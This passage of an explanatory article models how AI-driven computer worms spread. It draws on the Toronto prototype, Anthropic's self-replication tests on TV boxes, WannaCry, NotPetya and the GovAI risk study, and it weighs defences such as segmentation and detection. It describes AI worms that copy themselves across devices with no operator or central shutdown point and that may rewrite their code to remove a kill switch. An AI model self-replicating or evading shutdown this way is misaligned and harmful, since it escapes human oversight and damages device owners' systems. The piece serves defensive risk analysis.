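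In the model, every machine can also reach every other, as in the Toronto network. If the wholesaler divided its 450 machines into 15 segments of 30, a worm that took over a whole segment would hold about 7% of the network. To spread further, it would have to cross a firewall, and each attempt would be an unusual connection that could raise an alert. Guan and colleagues recommend very small segments and "zero trust", a design that checks identity and permission afresh for every access request, even from inside the network. They also advise removing unneeded software, since each program is another possible way in.

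Machines that have to reach all the others, such as the server that installs updates, weaken segmentation. An infected warehouse PC might be able to attack five machines, while that server could attack 450. An average value of b hides this difference. Hardening the server could do more to stop a worm than hardening a hundred PCs chosen at random. An administrator password that works in every segment would also undo much of the benefit of segmentation.

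Forgotten machines can keep an outbreak going in a network that is otherwise well defended. Suppose a company removes infected machines within a day on average, which would be fast enough to stop the Toronto worm, but leaves one machine in ten unchecked. In the model, all of the unchecked machines end up infected and keep attacking the rest. At any moment, about 13% of the machines that the company does check are infected too. Better monitoring of the checked machines would reduce that share, but to end the outbreak the company would have to find the forgotten ones.

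### Household devices

A company with even moderate monitoring has a good chance of stopping a worm as slow as the Toronto prototype. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, making a similar point about Palisade's replication tests. He said that the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that the results might look far less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring".

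Few people monitor their television. Household devices stay insecure because manufacturers made many of them cheaply, some exist mainly for illegal streaming, and some of the companies behind them have closed, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026). The owner of an infected TV box that still plays films also has little reason to investigate, because the harm falls on somebody else. The criminals who used the Mirai botnet in 2016 were aiming at Sony's PlayStation Network, according to Engadget, but they also overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and cut off many people who had no connection with Sony.

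In the model, c is then close to zero, and even a very slow worm can grow. Anthropic estimated that its larger test model, running on TV boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours to prepare one new device. If running the model takes 15 boxes, a group would have to capture 15 more before a second copy could start, which would take 44 to 94 days at that pace. A company that removed infected machines within two weeks would easily stop such a worm. The worm would keep growing among TV boxes if they stayed infected for more than about three months on average.

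The conventional botnet Kimwolf comprised more than two million devices, which suggests that very large numbers of devices can stay infected at once, although this is evidence about the devices' owners, not about AI. Kimwolf also had human operators, whereas an AI-driven worm might have none. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying there would be "no centralized point to shut off".

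Michael Bailey, the worm researcher at Georgia Tech, thinks AI will mainly change who does the work. Mirai already ran on routers and cameras with different kinds of chip, but a person had to adapt it to each one. If a model can do that, a worm can reach types of device that were too rare to be worth a programmer's time. Bailey doesn't think Anthropic's experiments demonstrated this convincingly.

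The neglected devices matter to companies too. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told AFP in remarks published by The Standard that AI makes even a corner coffee shop or an old laptop in a basement useful as a starting point for attacks on better targets. Such machines are like the unchecked machines in the earlier example, except that no company can go and find them. Internet providers could cut off infected devices or warn their owners, which would raise c without relying on the owners to notice anything. Anthropic advises hardening systems against AI worms but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

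### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two most damaging worms on record both spread in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reconstructs how they did so. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built by 2012 and used for espionage. It attacked an old Windows protocol for sharing files, worked without a password or a click, and gave the attacker full control of the machine. About 400 million systems were vulnerable before Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers, a group that had stolen the exploit, published it.

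North Korea's WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the fix. Each infected machine scanned its own network and random internet addresses for others that lacked the fix. The worm then encrypted the victim's files and displayed a ransom demand, which alerted victims immediately, but only after their files were encrypted. It stopped spreading freely because a security researcher discovered an accidental kill switch, a feature in its code that made it shut down. It encrypted no new systems after seven hours, by which time it had infected about 230,000.

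If WannaCry started on one machine and reached all 230,000 in those seven hours, it doubled about every 24 minutes. The figure is rough because the attackers may have started on many machines. To stop the spread at that speed, defenders would have had to remove each infected machine in about half an hour on average. If removal had taken a day, the worm would have died out only if owners had already patched about 98% of the machines that were still vulnerable. The kill switch worked because it reduced b to almost nothing everywhere at once, without anyone having to find the infected machines. Defenders cannot count on the next worm having a kill switch, and a worm that rewrites its own code, as the Toronto prototype sometimes did, might remove one.

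NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the fix. Its Russian makers got it into Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of the country's firms used. Once inside a network, it used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit against machines without the fix. It could also take over patched machines, by using a free tool called Mimikatz to read passwords from an infected machine's memory and then logging in elsewhere with ordinary administration tools. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a network that was otherwise up to date.

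NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files, and the demand was probably meant to make the attack look like ordinary crime. The worm's design let it spread only within networks, not from one to another, but it still got beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had computers there that ran M.E.Doc and were connected to its network in other countries. The worm also hit many companies in Russia. Stronger barriers between Maersk's Ukrainian computers and the rest of its network might have contained the damage, if no stolen password worked on both sides.

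Neither outbreak is a good example of detection stopping a worm. The history of earlier worms is better evidence about hardening than about detection. Halstead and Righetti examined a list of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, 13 of which took place before 2005. In 2004 Microsoft changed the default settings for updates in Windows XP, and the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5% to 90%. In the model, a change of that size cuts a worm's growth rate by almost nine-tenths. Email filters also became much better at blocking the messages that most early worms used to spread. The list is a weak source because it depends on damage claims that nobody can verify, but Halstead and Righetti think the decline in major attacks is real.

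### Whether a worm needs a rare exploit

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another WannaCry is obtaining what they call an "elite exploit". This is one that needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with administrator rights or higher, and works on more than ten million systems. They treat the 2017 leak of EternalBlue as a natural experiment. The list contains no major worm between 2009 and 2016, then two within about ten weeks of the leak. The agency's analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The rest of the software is cheap by comparison, since a program that encrypts or wipes files typically sells for about $1,000.

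Halstead and Righetti's evidence also shows that a leaked exploit is not enough to produce a destructive worm. Thousands of individual hackers could have used EternalBlue once it was public, but the two destructive worms came from states, and one of them, WannaCry, still contained numerous errors. They conclude that building the rest of a worm takes considerable skill, though probably much less than developing the exploit. Calif's work on WeWorm suggests that AI could reduce the skill needed for both.

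Guan and colleagues disagree that rare exploits are what matter. They point out that most real attacks use published flaws, missing updates and misconfigurations, and they built their worm to do the same. With every machine weighted equally, its exploitation attempts succeeded about as often against catalogued bugs (52%) as against more general weaknesses such as default passwords (55%). One of the flaws they planted was the one that EternalBlue exploits, which Microsoft had fixed nine years earlier.

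Part of the disagreement comes from studying different worms. Halstead and Righetti study worms that destroy data and cannot change their code after release, and they leave out those that build botnets. Such a worm can cause billions of dollars of damage only if it has one method that works almost everywhere. The Toronto worm tries a different method on each machine, which takes much longer but does not require anything rare. Detection is a much better defence against this kind of worm. Each copy needs hundreds of exchanges with a model for each target, which gives a security team a day or more to find it, while WannaCry left almost no time to react. An attacker with an elite exploit could also give it to an AI-driven worm, which could then spread quickly at first and work out other attacks for the remaining machines.

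The older worms on the GovAI list give Guan and colleagues some support. Only five of the 17 used an elite exploit. ILOVEYOU, which reached about 50 million systems in 2000, spread through email attachments that people opened. It took an estimated two weeks of one person's work. Ordinary methods were enough when defences were weak, and they may still be enough on household devices and in badly maintained networks, even if well-maintained Windows machines now require something much harder to build.

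### Damage estimates and the value of a head start

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Others report more than $4 billion for WannaCry, but Halstead and Righetti argue that many published estimates of worm damage are unreliable. They also think that modest changes to the code could have raised the damage from either worm to around $100 billion.

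To estimate the future risk, they divide attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group they multiply the chance that it could launch a destructive worm within a year by the chance that at least one member would want to. If the result for group i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected damage from the first attack is P multiplied by the damage from one attack. Suppose that states have a 5% chance a year of launching a worm that does $10 billion of damage, and nobody else can launch one. The expected damage is then $0.5 billion a year. If AI also gives individual hackers a 20% chance, P rises to 24% and the expected damage to $2.4 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show why the study concentrates on AI that helps less skilled attackers, who are numerous and have released worms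 before.

In the study's scenario, an AI model enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In its risk model, this would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Under that scenario, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

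These figures are useful mainly as orders of magnitude. The survey had 21 respondents in its first wave and 17 in its second, only four of whom were cybersecurity experts. The organisers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The risk model assumes defenders gain nothing from the same AI, so it leaves out the main argument of people who expect AI to help defenders. The survey ended before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The median expert had expected the scenario to happen in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think it has happened yet, because nobody has publicly released a model of that strength without strong safeguards.

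Respondents in the first wave were also asked about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before a model's parameters became public. Four months is the low end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought that a head start would reduce the risk compared with immediate release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

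NotPetya partly supports the doubters. Microsoft's customers had 105 days to install the fix, and for the last six weeks they knew that another worm was using the flaw. Enough machines still lacked the fix for NotPetya to get a foothold, and it then used stolen passwords to spread to many machines that had the fix.
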